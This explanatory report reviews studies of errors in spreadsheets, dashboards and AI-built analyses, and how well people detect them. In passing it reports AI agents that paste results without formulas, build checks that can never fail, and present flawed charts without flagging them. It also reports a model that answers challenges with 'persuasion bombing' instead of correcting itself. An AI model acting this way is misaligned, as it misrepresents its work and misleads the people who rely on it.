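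The evidence on confidence comes from people who built spreadsheets, not people who inspected them. In an experiment that Panko describes, the builders' median estimate of the chance that they had made an error was 10%, but 86% had made one. When the researchers asked in class who thought they were among the 14% without errors, well over half raised their hands. People may be less attached to a workbook that someone else built, but in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, most of the programmers who handed over faulty AI-written code were also confident in it.

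### When AI systems read a workbook

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tests whether AI agents can answer questions about existing workbooks. It uses 70 requests from professionals in 13 fields, who wrote them as they would to a colleague, usually without saying where to look. Each request comes with the complete file it refers to, and the files contain 2.18 million filled cells in all. An agent has up to an hour and the software to search the file. An AI judge, which can also open the file, then marks the answer against a list of criteria, about 11 per task. An attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

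The researchers tested 20 configurations, each a model with a particular reasoning setting, five times per task. The best, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 30.3%. The median was 19.3%.

One task, which uses a workbook of rents, includes a request for a table of tenancies with "discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a right to end a lease early. Nine tenancies qualify, six because a discount is ending and three only because the tenant has a break. The model Muse Spark 1.3 listed the first six but missed the other three, which appear on a separate sheet, BreakClauses, where a filter hides one of them.

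| | Number of tenancies |
|---|---|
| Should be in the table | 9 |
| In the AI system's table | 6 |
| Wrongly included | 0 |
| Missing | 3 |

All six entries belong in the table, so a landlord who looked up each one in the workbook would find no error. To find the three missing tenants, the landlord would have to make the list again from the workbook, which is most of the original task. Otherwise, those tenants could leave without the landlord having planned for it.

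In another failed answer, GPT 6 Astra recommended two products for release and wrongly said that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification. Another sheet gave that information and showed that only one of the two products was cleared. A claim that information is missing is harder to check than a number, because the reader has to search every sheet.

### When AI systems build a workbook

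Building a workbook from scratch involves more decisions. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) describe MBABench-2.0 in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*. In each of its 101 tasks, an agent receives instructions and input data and must produce a complete financial model. They estimate that the longest task would take a modeller with at least three years of experience 33 hours. Agents work much faster than the estimated human times, but the best of the 20 agents passed only 16% of the tasks.

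The pass rate also reflects the quality of the layout. Judged on their numbers alone, the top agents solved most of the easy tasks, but the best agent got all the answers right in only 59% of tasks rated medium or harder and 45% of those rated hard. The 59% figure implies a 41% error rate, which makes checking worthwhile even for the slow lay reader in the earlier example, who needs 100 minutes on average to find an error. That reader gained nothing by checking when the error rate was 10%, but at 41% the same formula gives a checking time of 88 minutes, provided the reader would recognise the error.

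The DayMonthYear model shows why recognition is hard. The agent must forecast a company's accounts for each day over ten years and then estimate its value on 20 July 2027. The usual method discounts future cash, because money that arrives later is worth less today. But a standard Excel function for this would value the company as of 31 December 2026, which is 201 days too early, so the agent must add a step to move the value forward.

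Suppose the function returns 100 million and the discount rate is 8% a year (both figures are invented). The value on the required date is then

100 × 1.08^(201/365) ≈ 104.3 million.

An agent that skips the last step reports 100 million, which is about 4% too low, though nothing about the figure looks wrong. Only someone who knows the valuation date and how the function treats dates would notice the error.

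Another trap in the same task is that months differ in length. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February, but an agent that divides the yearly cost of $36,500 by twelve gives both months $3,041.67. The yearly total is still right, so comparing it with the accounts would not reveal the error.

Only one agent, the model Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork software, answered all 130 questions in this task correctly. Seven others misread one question and reported the shareholders' capital balance (933.6 million) instead of the cash movement (26.4 million). Both figures come from the same financial model, so a reader who does not know the difference between them has no reason to prefer the correct one.

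### Reading the scores

The professionals who wrote the GDP.xlsx tasks each started from a workflow in which leading AI models had already failed them. The scores therefore measure performance on difficult requests and probably understate how well the same models handle ordinary spreadsheet requests.

All-or-nothing marking also lowers the scores. If its misses were independent, an agent with a 92% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would pass only about 40% of the time, close to the best result. Real misses are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Strict marking still makes sense for some purposes. A list of tenancies with a third of its entries missing is a bad basis for a rent forecast even if the remaining entries are correct, though a reader who only wants a rough idea of next year's rent might accept it.

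MBABench-2.0 checks each workbook against 105 to 126 criteria, depending on the task, including whether numbers are right-aligned. To pass, a workbook needs correct answers and no more than eight other faults, with separate limits for each level of importance. The Fable 5.1 workbook that answered all 130 questions failed because its dates and ten-year horizon were fixed and it broke when important inputs changed a lot. The agents had received a guide to the expected conventions. Layout can have practical consequences. Poeltl and colleagues recall that in 2008 Barclays accidentally bought 179 additional assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers because of an unclear spreadsheet.

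An AI judge assesses most of these criteria. On 12 workbooks that human experts also assessed, it missed 11.1% of the faults they found and wrongly failed 1.8% of the criteria they considered satisfied. It is therefore too lenient on the whole, and the true pass rate may be below 16%. The 59% and 45% do not depend on the judge, because a fixed rule compares the answers with the correct ones. Under that rule, a single wrong, missing or pasted-in answer fails the task.

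Neither benchmark has a human baseline, meaning a score for professionals working under the same conditions. Poeltl and colleagues argue that a human pass rate would vary too much with the modellers' experience, their time and whether a colleague reviewed their work. This is true, but a study could fix and state those conditions, and without any baseline the scores cannot show whether an AI system is worse than the person it might replace. The human audits are a reason not to assume that it is, because people's spreadsheets also do badly under strict rules. At most seven (14%) of the 50 workbooks that Powell and colleagues audited would have passed an all-or-nothing rule. That figure is not a baseline for either benchmark, because the workbooks averaged more than 5,000 formulas and an error anywhere counted.

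The GDP.xlsx scores are from 30 September 2026, and newer models may already do better. Where Garre and colleagues tested two versions of the same model, the newer one scored higher, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 28 percentage points above Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Which errors show on the page

People and AI systems appear to make different kinds of mistakes. Of the 281 wrong results in the human audit, 49% came from formulas that pointed to the wrong cell and 32% from faulty logic. Poeltl and colleagues examined every AI attempt with wrong answers and attributed 44% to misread instructions, 28% to a lack of professional judgement, 15% to failures of delivery such as blank answer cells, and 11% to mistakes in building the spreadsheet model. In the other 2%, the agent left in absurd results, such as a share of customers using a product that grew past 100%. Among the Claude and GPT agents, misreadings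 and poor judgement accounted for 85% of the faulty attempts.

Part of the contrast comes from the methods. The auditors of human workbooks had not seen the instructions, so they could not tell whether the builder had misread them. They could also rarely check the data, though the managers whom Caulkins and colleagues interviewed mentioned inaccurate data more often than any other fault. Panko reports that when researchers gave people a task with a known answer, omissions made up 31% of the errors in one experiment and 53% in another, so people evidently misunderstand tasks too. A more likely difference is that the best AI systems make fewer mechanical mistakes, such as pointing a formula at the wrong cell.

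That is unhelpful for readers, since the errors that disappear first are often the easiest to see.

| Error | Who makes it | What the reader sees | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank answer or error message | AI systems, especially weaker ones | The fault itself | A glance |
| Number stored as text | People | The right digits above a total that is too low | Adding up the visible figures |
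| Formula pointing to the wrong cell | Mostly people | A plausible number | Opening the formula |
| Number in place of a formula | Both | A number that is often correct | Clicking on the cell |
| Missing items | Both | A list in which every entry is right | Making the list again from the source |
| Misread instruction | Both | A plausible number | Comparing the method with the request |

In the fourth row, the number is usually right, but the workbook doesn't contain the calculation behind it. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests for an earlier version of the benchmark, some agents calculated results elsewhere and pasted them into the workbook. In a trading simulation with more than 1,000 rows, a web version of Claude filled the output columns with correct numbers and no formulas. A manager who opens such a file cannot see how the agent reached the results,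 and the numbers do not change when the inputs do. If the shop owner corrects Shop C's revenue from 90 to 60, a total with a formula falls from 270 to 240, but a pasted total stays at 270.

People do this as well. Powell and colleagues found 182 cases of numbers typed into formulas, 151 of which had not made any result wrong. Panko cites a survey of an Australian mining company in which about 30% of spreadsheets had numbers typed over formulas, usually because the user had not realised that the cell contained a formula.

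A correct number can also come from a wrong formula. In another MBABench task, an agent added up the wrong quarters but still got the expected figure because the quarterly values were so close to each other. Comparing the result with the correct answer would not have revealed the error, and the formula might have produced a wrong number as soon as someone updated the data.

Professional workbooks often include built-in checks, and AI agents add them too, but these checks can reassure a reader without testing much. In one MBABench-2.0 task, an agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always falls within that range, so the check could never fail. Dozens of other workbooks had a summary cell that could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In one, the summary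 formula counted cells that read "FAIL" but ignored cells with error messages. A reader can test such a cell without understanding the formula by typing an obviously wrong number into a copy of the workbook and seeing whether the "OK" disappears.

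## Dashboards and charts: how readers misread them

Many people who make decisions with data use a dashboard instead of a workbook. A dashboard is a screen of charts and key figures that software updates as new data arrive. Each bar or line may summarise thousands of records that the reader never sees.

### From data to dashboard

Somebody selects the data, cleans them, aggregates them (combines many records into totals or averages) and draws a chart, which the reader then interprets. An error can enter at any of these steps. The examples in the table come from *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (McNutt, Kindlmann and Correll, 2020).

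| Step | Example of an error | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting | A crime map uses police reports and emergency calls, which leave out much financial crime | Knowing where the data came from |
| Cleaning | Some sales of product A are under "a", so a filter misses them and product B seems to sell better | A list of all the product names in the data |
| Aggregating | A total hides three months of missing records, so sales seem to have fallen | The number of records for each month |
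| Drawing | An axis starts at 55, which makes a 4% rise look like a 30% rise | The labels on the axis |
| Reading | A reader concludes that using more energy lengthens lives, because both have risen | Thinking of other explanations |

McNutt and colleagues define a visualization mirage as a chart that seems at first to support a message, although a closer look at the chart, data or analysis would cast serious doubt on that message. A chart that fails to appear or is visibly garbled is not a mirage, because nobody would believe it.

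In the paper's main example, an analyst charts the world's energy use from 2000 to 2012. The total drops sharply in the last year because far fewer countries have figures for 2012, but a reader might take the drop for a worldwide turn to saving energy. The analyst tries to fix this by charting the average per country instead. That average shoots up in 2012 because the only countries left are members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that use more energy than the others.

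Suppose four countries use 100, 20, 20 and 20 units of energy every year, but only the first has reported its latest figure. The total falls from 160 to 100 and the average rises from 40 to 100, although no country's energy use has changed.

Readers can't see the problem in the energy chart, because the line doesn't show that records are missing. To notice it, they would need the data, or at least a count of the countries behind each point. With the axis that starts at 55, anyone who reads the labels can correct their first impression. Lessons in chart reading can therefore help people who misread a correct chart, but they offer little protection against a chart that is wrong.

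### Misreading a correct chart

The best-known trick in chart design is cutting off the bottom of the vertical axis. Suppose two bars stand for 50 and 60. If the axis starts at zero, the second bar is 20% taller than the first, but if it starts at 40, the second bar is twice as tall.

*Truncating the Y-Axis* (Correll, Bertini and Franconeri, 2019) tested how much starting a chart's y-axis above zero affects readers' judgments of change, and whether designers can prevent the effect. In the first experiment, 40 people saw charts whose axes started at 0%, 25% or 50%, and rated how large or fast the change was on a five-point scale. Starting at 25% instead of 0% raised the average rating by 0.36 points. Line charts and bar charts did not differ significantly, although many chart design guides forbid truncation only for bars.

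In the second experiment, with 32 people, each truncated chart had a visible warning, either a break in the bars and the axis or bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither design reduced the ratings significantly. In case people had not looked at the numbers, the third experiment had 25 people type in the values of the first and last bars before giving each rating. Truncation did not make their estimates of the change less accurate, but they still rated the change as larger when the axis was cut off, evidently going by the picture even though they knew the numbers.

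Teaching does not remove the effect either. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) found it in 83.5% of participants across five studies, and it persisted after they had learned how truncation works. Scores on a graph literacy test did not predict who was more susceptible. Doctoral students in quantitative fields were slightly more resistant than those in the humanities, but only when nobody had warned them.

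Redrawing a misleading chart seems to work better than warning readers about it. *Debunking strategies for misleading bar charts* (Wijnker, Smeets and colleagues) compared four ways of correcting bar charts with manipulated axes. All four helped, but an accurate version of the chart helped most.

The amount of harm a truncated axis does is less certain. Correll and colleagues point out that no rule determines how large a difference should feel, and that a temperature chart starting at zero degrees Fahrenheit would make global warming almost invisible. *Misleading graphs in context* describes an experiment in which a representative US sample read line graphs together with a story. Their judgements depended more on the story than on the axis. Truncation shifted their estimates of percentages, but mainly among people with low graph literacy. A manager who knows that sales normally vary by 5%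 from month to month also has context, and may be harder to mislead than someone rating bars that represent no real quantity.

Logarithmic scales cause more serious mistakes. Equal distances stand for equal amounts on an ordinary linear scale, but for equal ratios on a logarithmic one, so the step from 10 to 100 is as high as the step from 100 to 1,000. Suppose an epidemic's total deaths rise from 5,000 to 10,000 in one week and to 18,000 in the next. More people die in the second week, but the line on a logarithmic chart is flatter there, because an increase of 80% is less than a doubling.

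Newspapers printed charts with both linear and logarithmic scales during the COVID-19 pandemic. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed 2,074 US residents the country's death toll on one of the two scales and asked in which of two successive six-day periods it had risen more. They then asked a similar question about an invented infection. The percentages below are calculated from their regression results.

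| | Linear scale | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer about COVID-19 deaths | 84% | 41% |
| Right answer about an invented infection | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate forecast of deaths a week later | 41% | 30% |

People who guessed would have been right half the time, so a score of 10% means that nearly everyone misread the chart in the same way, presumably by taking the steeper stretch for the larger number of deaths. Those who answered correctly about COVID-19 may have remembered the news coverage.

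However, the question about which increase was larger suits a linear scale, while a question about whether growth was slowing would have suited a logarithmic one. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that logarithmic charts helped people foresee how fast an epidemic would grow. The better scale depends on what the reader needs to know, and the designer of a general-purpose dashboard may not have asked.

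Misreading a chart does not necessarily change which policies people support. Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, showed 2,500 Canadians a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. Support for the stay-at-home order was nearly the same in all three groups. However, 54% of all respondents supported the order fully, which left little room for a chart to raise support. Romano and colleagues report that the scale affected worry and policy preferences, but these effects became statistically significant only after they adjusted for people's other answers. Those included answers about the charts, which the scale itself had changed, so the adjusted comparison no longer isolates the effect of the scale. Without the adjustment, their results are compatible with the Canadian ones.

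Even a plain bar chart can confuse people. *Replacing bar graphs of continuous data with more informative graphics* cites research in which one person in five thought the end of a bar marked the highest value in the data, when it marked the average. If a bar showed an average wait of ten minutes, such a reader might believe that no customer waited longer, when about half of them did.

### Patterns that are only chance

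A reader can also interpret a correct chart correctly and still draw a false conclusion, if the pattern in it arose by chance. This becomes likely when people look at many charts. Suppose an analyst compares 20 groups of customers with the rest, and a statistical test flags any difference so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. If no group really differs and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is

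1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or 64%.

If an analyst tests 20 groups that don't really differ, using a 5% threshold, on average one will seem special by chance. Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. With a threshold of 0.25% for each test, the chance of any false finding falls to just under 5%, but the analyst will also miss more real differences.

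A dashboard makes it easy to compare many figures. If it tracks 20 figures and highlights any that fall outside the range they stay within in 95% of normal weeks, it will highlight about one a week, or 52 a year, even when nothing unusual is happening. Someone who can filter by five regions and four age groups can make 20 comparisons in a few clicks, and will probably remember only the interesting ones.

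*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people mistake chance patterns for real ones. The researchers gave 28 students with some training in statistics up to 15 minutes to use charts to explore data about shoppers or sleepers. The students were asked to treat the data as a sample and report reliable observations about the whole population. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which relationships were real. Over 60% of the reported insights were false. When students claimed that a pattern existed, rather than that there was none, they were wrong 74% of the time on average.

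The researchers also reconstructed what each student had looked at, using eye tracking and a joint review of the recording. Each student had reported five or six insights, but had also made about 22 other comparisons that they did not think worth mentioning. When the researchers statistically tested only the reported insights, on the same data, the share of false ones among those that passed fell to 11%, still twice the intended 5%. It fell to about 5% when the tests also accounted for the unreported comparisons, or when the researchers used fresh data. A reader who receives only the finished chart cannot account for unreported comparisons, because they don't know how many charts the analyst discarded.

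Whether 60% is alarming depends on what the students were trying to do. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) object that the students had no reason to be cautious, since there was no penalty for a false insight, and that their charts did not show how uncertain an average was. Their own experiment added a penalty and showed the uncertainty. They asked 180 people to act as a manager deciding which sales regions were profitable on average, based on the profits of 20 of each region's 200 stores. Participants saw 12, 16 or 20 regional charts at a time. They won 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so, which the researchers intended to encourage them to keep false findings below 25% of all the regions they marked.

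None of the charts made this easy, but some helped. One group saw only a dot for each store, and most of them counted the dots above and below zero. Counting can mislead, because if 11 stores each earn 1 and nine each lose 5, most stores are profitable but the average is a loss of 1.7. This group did worse than a simple statistical rule that ignored the number of charts, and about 45% of that rule's findings were false. When the charts showed an average with a range of uncertainty, 39% of people's findings were false, and when they showed a curve of likely averages, 34% were. People who saw these charts were more cautious, so they also missed more profitable regions.

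Participants were about as likely to mark an unprofitable region when they saw 20 charts as when they saw 12, although they should have been more cautious with 20. Only two of the 180 described a strategy that took the number of charts into account from the start.

This task is closer than rating bars to how a manager uses a dashboard, but the typical participant finished in 26 minutes and learned their score after every round. Real managers know their stores, see the same charts every week and may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. The 34% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many dashboard decisions are wrong. Participants' failure to allow for the number of charts is more likely to carry over to real use, because an ordinary dashboard gives no feedback that would correct it.

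### From a question to a query

So far, the reader of a chart could assume that a person had decided what it should show. With an AI tool, the reader types a question and the tool makes most of those decisions. If the data are in a database, the tool usually sends the question and the names of the tables and columns to a language model. The model writes a query, which is an instruction to the database in a language such as SQL. The database runs the query and returns a table, which the tool turns into a chart.

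Suppose a manager asks, "How many active customers did we have in March?" The model might write a query that counts the distinct customer numbers in March's orders, or it might write a different query.

| What the query counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Customers who ordered at least once in March | 800 |
| Orders in March | 1,150 |
| Accounts with the status "active" today | 2,300 |

All three queries are valid. The database would reject a misspelled column name or a missing bracket, but it can't check whether a query matches what the manager meant. The second query is wrong because one customer can place several orders. Choosing between the first and the third requires the company's definition of an active customer, which may be recorded only in a policy document or known only to the finance director.

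The title "Active customers, March" would fit any of the three numbers. "Customers with at least one order in March" would be more useful, since a manager who cannot read SQL could compare it with the definition they had in mind. That comparison helps only if the title matches the query that ran, and AI-written descriptions are sometimes wrong about the query.

A live dashboard reruns its query at every update, so a mistake in the query recurs each time. Occasionally this makes the mistake noticeable. If the query for March counts accounts that are active today, the March figure will keep changing in April, and a manager may wonder why. Other queries are right at first and go wrong later, as when a second entry for one product made the query count the shop owner's sales twice.

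Benchmarks of these tools typically compare the result of the AI's query with a reference answer. A wrong query can pass this test. For example, if every customer in the test data ordered exactly once, counting orders gives the same number as counting customers. The test can also reject a correct query, because reference answers are sometimes wrong, as some were in the set that *Human-Level Text-to-SQL* examined. If the test questions spell out every definition, which busy managers rarely do, the score is also weak evidence of how well a tool handles ambiguous requests.

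### How people judge charts made by AI

Of the 18 practitioners interviewed for *Vibe Analysis*, 17 used language models in designing charts. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) studied 20 people who had no training in data analysis or design and had never made charts with programs such as Excel. Each received a file about films or cars and completed three tasks with ChatGPT, such as showing a film investor which genres perform better. They had no time limit, and then wrote down three to five insights per task.

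The 60 sessions produced 178 charts, 50 of which had truncated axes. The researchers judged 22 charts unusable and another 20 barely usable. ChatGPT did not identify any of these 42 as a problem. For 30 of them it suggested an improvement but presented the change as optional, and for the other 12 it did not mention the issue. Participants who noticed a fault often could not get it fixed, and 11 of their 16 attempts to tidy a cluttered chart failed.

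The participants were still fairly satisfied, rating their confidence at 3.73 and their satisfaction at 3.93 on average on five-point scales. Several trusted ChatGPT because it did what they asked or because the charts looked clear. One called a chart "very understandable, clear and easy to understand", although that person's charts had 2.4 design flaws on average. Eight of the 20 expressed some scepticism, but the researchers found only three attempts to verify the data in all 60 sessions.

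Participants wrote down 11 factually incorrect insights out of at least 180, or at most about 6%. That is far below the 60% in Zgraggen and colleagues' experiment, but the two figures measure different things. Zgraggen's students had to generalise from a sample to a population, whereas a statement about a film file can be true of the file and still be a poor guide for an investor. All 11 errors came from participants misreading charts, not from ChatGPT's text, and in ten cases the chart was cluttered, poorly designed or hard to use. ChatGPT also misinterpreted 33 of the charts, sometimes describing colours that were not there.

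Some technical training may not be enough to catch subtle flaws. For *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), ten computer science students judged AI-generated charts. The researchers noticed that the students tired when they had many charts to judge and tended to accept charts with small visual defects. A wrong calculation behind a tidy chart would be harder to catch than these defects, which anyone could see.

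Two of Lee and colleagues' participants asked ChatGPT for a chart of film budgets and earnings over time and received line charts of almost identical design but with opposite trends. One showed the average per film and the other the total for each year. Both can be correct. If ten films earn 20 million each in one year and 40 films earn 15 million each in a later one, total earnings triple from 200 to 600 million while the average falls by a quarter. Each participant saw only one of the charts, so neither had reason to suspect the opposite trend. Asking whether the line showed an average or a total would have revealed the choice of measure, and the three recorded attempts at verification were mostly questions of this kind.

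## Experiments in which non-specialists looked for errors in AI work

The people who made charts with ChatGPT rarely tried to verify anything, but nobody had asked them to look for mistakes. In a small experiment, Virk and Liu asked their participants to do so. The participants' position was close to that of an end reader who knows the business, cannot read code and has to decide whether an AI analysis is sound.

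### Ten professionals and eight flawed analyses

The ten participants worked in marketing, sales or business development in the United States or Britain. All had a degree and used marketing data at least once a month, but none had worked in programming or data science. Of 26 marketing and sales professionals whom Virk and Liu asked, 18 already analysed data with tools like ChatGPT daily or weekly.

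Each participant judged eight AI analyses of 27 weeks of marketing and sales data from an invented television company. The requests were broad, as managers' requests often are. For example, some asked why sales suddenly peak on certain dates or how discounts affect sales. The language model Llama 3.1 wrote a program for each request, revised it until it ran without an error message, and described its methods and results in plain language. The researchers corrected any description that did not match the program. Participants saw the descriptions but not the code.

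Participants had good reasons to look hard for errors. A highlighted note on each task warned that the AI's work often contained mistakes, some difficult to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words and list its shortcomings. The base pay was $8, and the three best performers earned another $6.

Even so, participants did not find any flaw consistently. Many were noticed by only one person. All ten missed some of the flaws that Virk and Liu call safety-critical, meaning they could lead to a bad decision if unnoticed.

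A lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. Of the 79 flaws that participants pointed out, 72% involved technical content, so people without training could raise valid technical objections. But they also missed flaws that they could have spotted with only some knowledge of marketing. When the AI explained the peaks in sales without considering holidays, most participants did not object. In another task, the AI searched for the levels of advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but only within the range the company had already tried. No participant objected that the company could spend more on advertising than it ever had. The same analysis also tried to optimise how often people saw a competitor's online adverts, which the company cannot control.

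As with spreadsheets, omissions were harder to spot than explicit mistakes. Some objections were wrong. For instance, one manager wanted to use more of the data to test a forecasting method than to build it.

### What an error of 134 million means

In one task, the AI had to choose a method for predicting sales. It compared linear regression, which assumes that sales rise or fall in a straight line with each factor, with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. It trained both on 80% of the data and tested them on the remaining 20%. It recommended the random forest because its mean squared error was lower, at about 134 million.

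To calculate a mean squared error, one takes the difference between each forecast and the actual figure, squares it and averages the squares:

MSE = [(y₁ − f₁)² + (y₂ − f₂)² + … + (yₙ − fₙ)²] / n,

where y is an actual figure and f is the forecast for it. If a method misses by 3,000 in one week and by 5,000 in another, the squares are 9 million and 25 million, and their average is 17 million. This looks enormous, but it is in squared units. The square root, about 4,100, is in the same units as sales and gives a rough idea of a typical miss.

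The random forest's mean squared error was 133,936,095, and the square root of that is about 11,600. Whether an error of that size is acceptable depends on typical sales. It is about 2% of weekly sales of 500,000, which may be good enough for a budget, but 58% of weekly sales of 20,000, which would make the forecasts nearly useless. The AI's description included neither the square root nor typical sales. It said only that the random forest had done better than the other method, and both might have been bad. The comparison also relied on 20% of 27 weeks, which is five or six weeks, so a single unusual week could have decided it.

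A manager could have asked how large the forecast errors usually were compared with normal sales. A marketing associate instead wrote that comparing two models "seemed to be a productive idea". A chief marketing officer came closer to the problem, complaining that there was "no data or illustration to back up the results".

### Clearer steps and more alternatives

Virk and Liu then tested two explanations for the missed flaws. Readers might overlook AI decisions buried in a paragraph, or might accept a decision because they cannot think of an alternative. For a second survey, with 18 new participants, the researchers divided every AI answer into separate steps. Half of the answers each person saw also listed two alternatives for each step.

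Seeing the steps made a substantial difference to how many people noticed the flaw in only one case. The AI was asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when they saw the steps alone, and four of nine did when they saw the steps and alternatives. In the first survey, five of ten had noticed it.

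These differences could easily be due to chance. If the layout had no effect, a gap at least as large as eight of nine against five of ten, or eight of nine against four of nine, would still occur 13% to 14% of the time by Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups. The second survey also used newly generated AI answers, so the layout was not the only difference between the two surveys.

People who saw alternatives found the most flaws on four of the eight tasks, though not flaws that the alternatives pointed to. On three others, people did better with the steps alone. Many alternatives, such as a different measure of forecasting error, were as technical as the method they were meant to question. Only some participants recognised that an alternative was better than what the AI had done, and neither professional experience nor time spent explained which ones did.

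### How far the result reaches

Ten people are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. If none of the ten notices a flaw, as many as 26% of similar professionals might still notice it (at 95% confidence). The list of flaws is also less reliable than a set of deliberately planted errors. It includes every valid flaw that any participant raised, so a flaw that only one person raised counted as a miss for the other nine. Some of the flaws are matters of judgement, such as the AI's failure to test whether advertising affects sales only after a delay.

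False alarms are even harder to assess, because all eight analyses had at least one flaw. Even a participant who distrusted everything would never have rejected a sound analysis. Virk and Liu describe some invalid criticisms, but their experiment cannot show how often non-specialists would reject sound analyses.

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and a current model would probably test more than one price. But the type of flaw may matter more than the age of the model. Poeltl and colleagues examined faulty spreadsheets from much newer agents and attributed most of the failures to misread instructions and poor professional judgement, the faults that these marketing professionals had to recognise.

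Hiding the code probably made little difference to people who could not have read it, and the researchers' corrections made the descriptions more trustworthy than they would be in ordinary use. But participants also could not make checks that a manager might make at work, such as asking the AI for a chart or comparing a figure with the company's own records. The survey therefore measures only how well people can judge an analysis by reading about it.

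### Skilled people with a wrong answer in front of them

A much larger experiment, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026; working paper 2023), tested how GPT-4 affected consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, who could do the work themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it (design and figures from the summary *Dell'Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). Some of them received a business case that the researchers had designed to defeat the AI by requiring the solver to combine a spreadsheet with information from interviews.

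In the task that Lijo reanalysed, 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60.0% of those with GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it. Because the groups were random, roughly 84.5% of the consultants in the other groups could have solved the case without AI. At least one in seven of all the consultants with GPT-4 therefore got a wrong answer that they would have avoided without it. They had the skill and the data, so they lacked either a reason to doubt the AI's answer or the will to work through the case again. The overview did not teach consultants when to distrust the AI, and may have made them more confident.

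On tasks that suited GPT-4, the consultants who used it completed 12.2% more work, 25.1% faster and with 40% higher quality. People who have mostly seen results like these have little reason to suspect the next answer. According to the business school MIT Sloan, Dell'Acqua warned managers that the limits of the AI's abilities were not obvious even to highly skilled workers. GPT-4 is an old model and a current one might solve the case, but the way people treat a confident wrong answer has probably changed less.

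Challenging the AI directly may not help either. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study of Boston Consulting Group professionals who tried to expose mistakes in AI output. The model responded with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing" instead of correcting itself.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on a data task in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists use an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, a fact included in the written instructions.

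If a user simply hands over the instructions, the agent invents the missing information. For example, it might label everyone who works more than 50 hours a week as a likely leaver, then use working hours to predict who has that label. The predictions would be almost perfect, but they would only reproduce the 50-hour rule and wouldn't show who actually leaves. Data scientists call this label leakage. In the researchers' own trials, it produced accuracy of about 90% or more, which a manager would naturally take as a sign of quality.

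Only 15 of the 20 participants presented a trained model, and 11 of those models were meaningless because of label leakage. People who delegated more to the agent completed more of the task but were more likely to hand in an invalid solution. Experts more often divided the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions, and they completed less of it. Participants who trusted the AI more were more confident, but their work was no better. Because there were only 20 participants, Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses. The time limit was also severe. The company had given job applicants several days for the same task, though without AI.

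### Learning from visible failures

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether 577 US adults would be more careful if they saw an AI tool fail more often. Each participant watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

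Participants could then bid for the chance to use the tool on a new diagram, with a reward of $0.50 if it succeeded. If someone expects it to succeed 90% of the time, a try is worth 90% of $0.50, or $0.45. The middle column of the table shows this value for each failure rate.

| Failures among ten attempts | Value of a try if the rate stays the same | Average bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
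| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

Between one failure and five, the tool's value fell by 20 cents, but the bids fell by only six. Taken literally, the bids imply that people expected the tool to fail about half the time whatever they had seen. Some may have disliked gambling or doubted that they could write a good prompt, which would also lower the bids. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

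The experiment showed participants every failure, so it measured how much they relied on the tool rather than whether they could find errors. It is still relevant to how long readers should spend checking, since that depends on their estimate of the error rate. Participants adjusted their estimates too little even with perfect information. They also relied too little on the best version of the tool, so people do not always trust AI too much.

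### Warnings and rewards

Many AI products carry a general warning that the system can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed the evidence on such warnings in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) and found weak, mixed effects. In one experiment, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising, since people given a description of where an AI system tends to fail became better at identifying its errors in three kinds of task.

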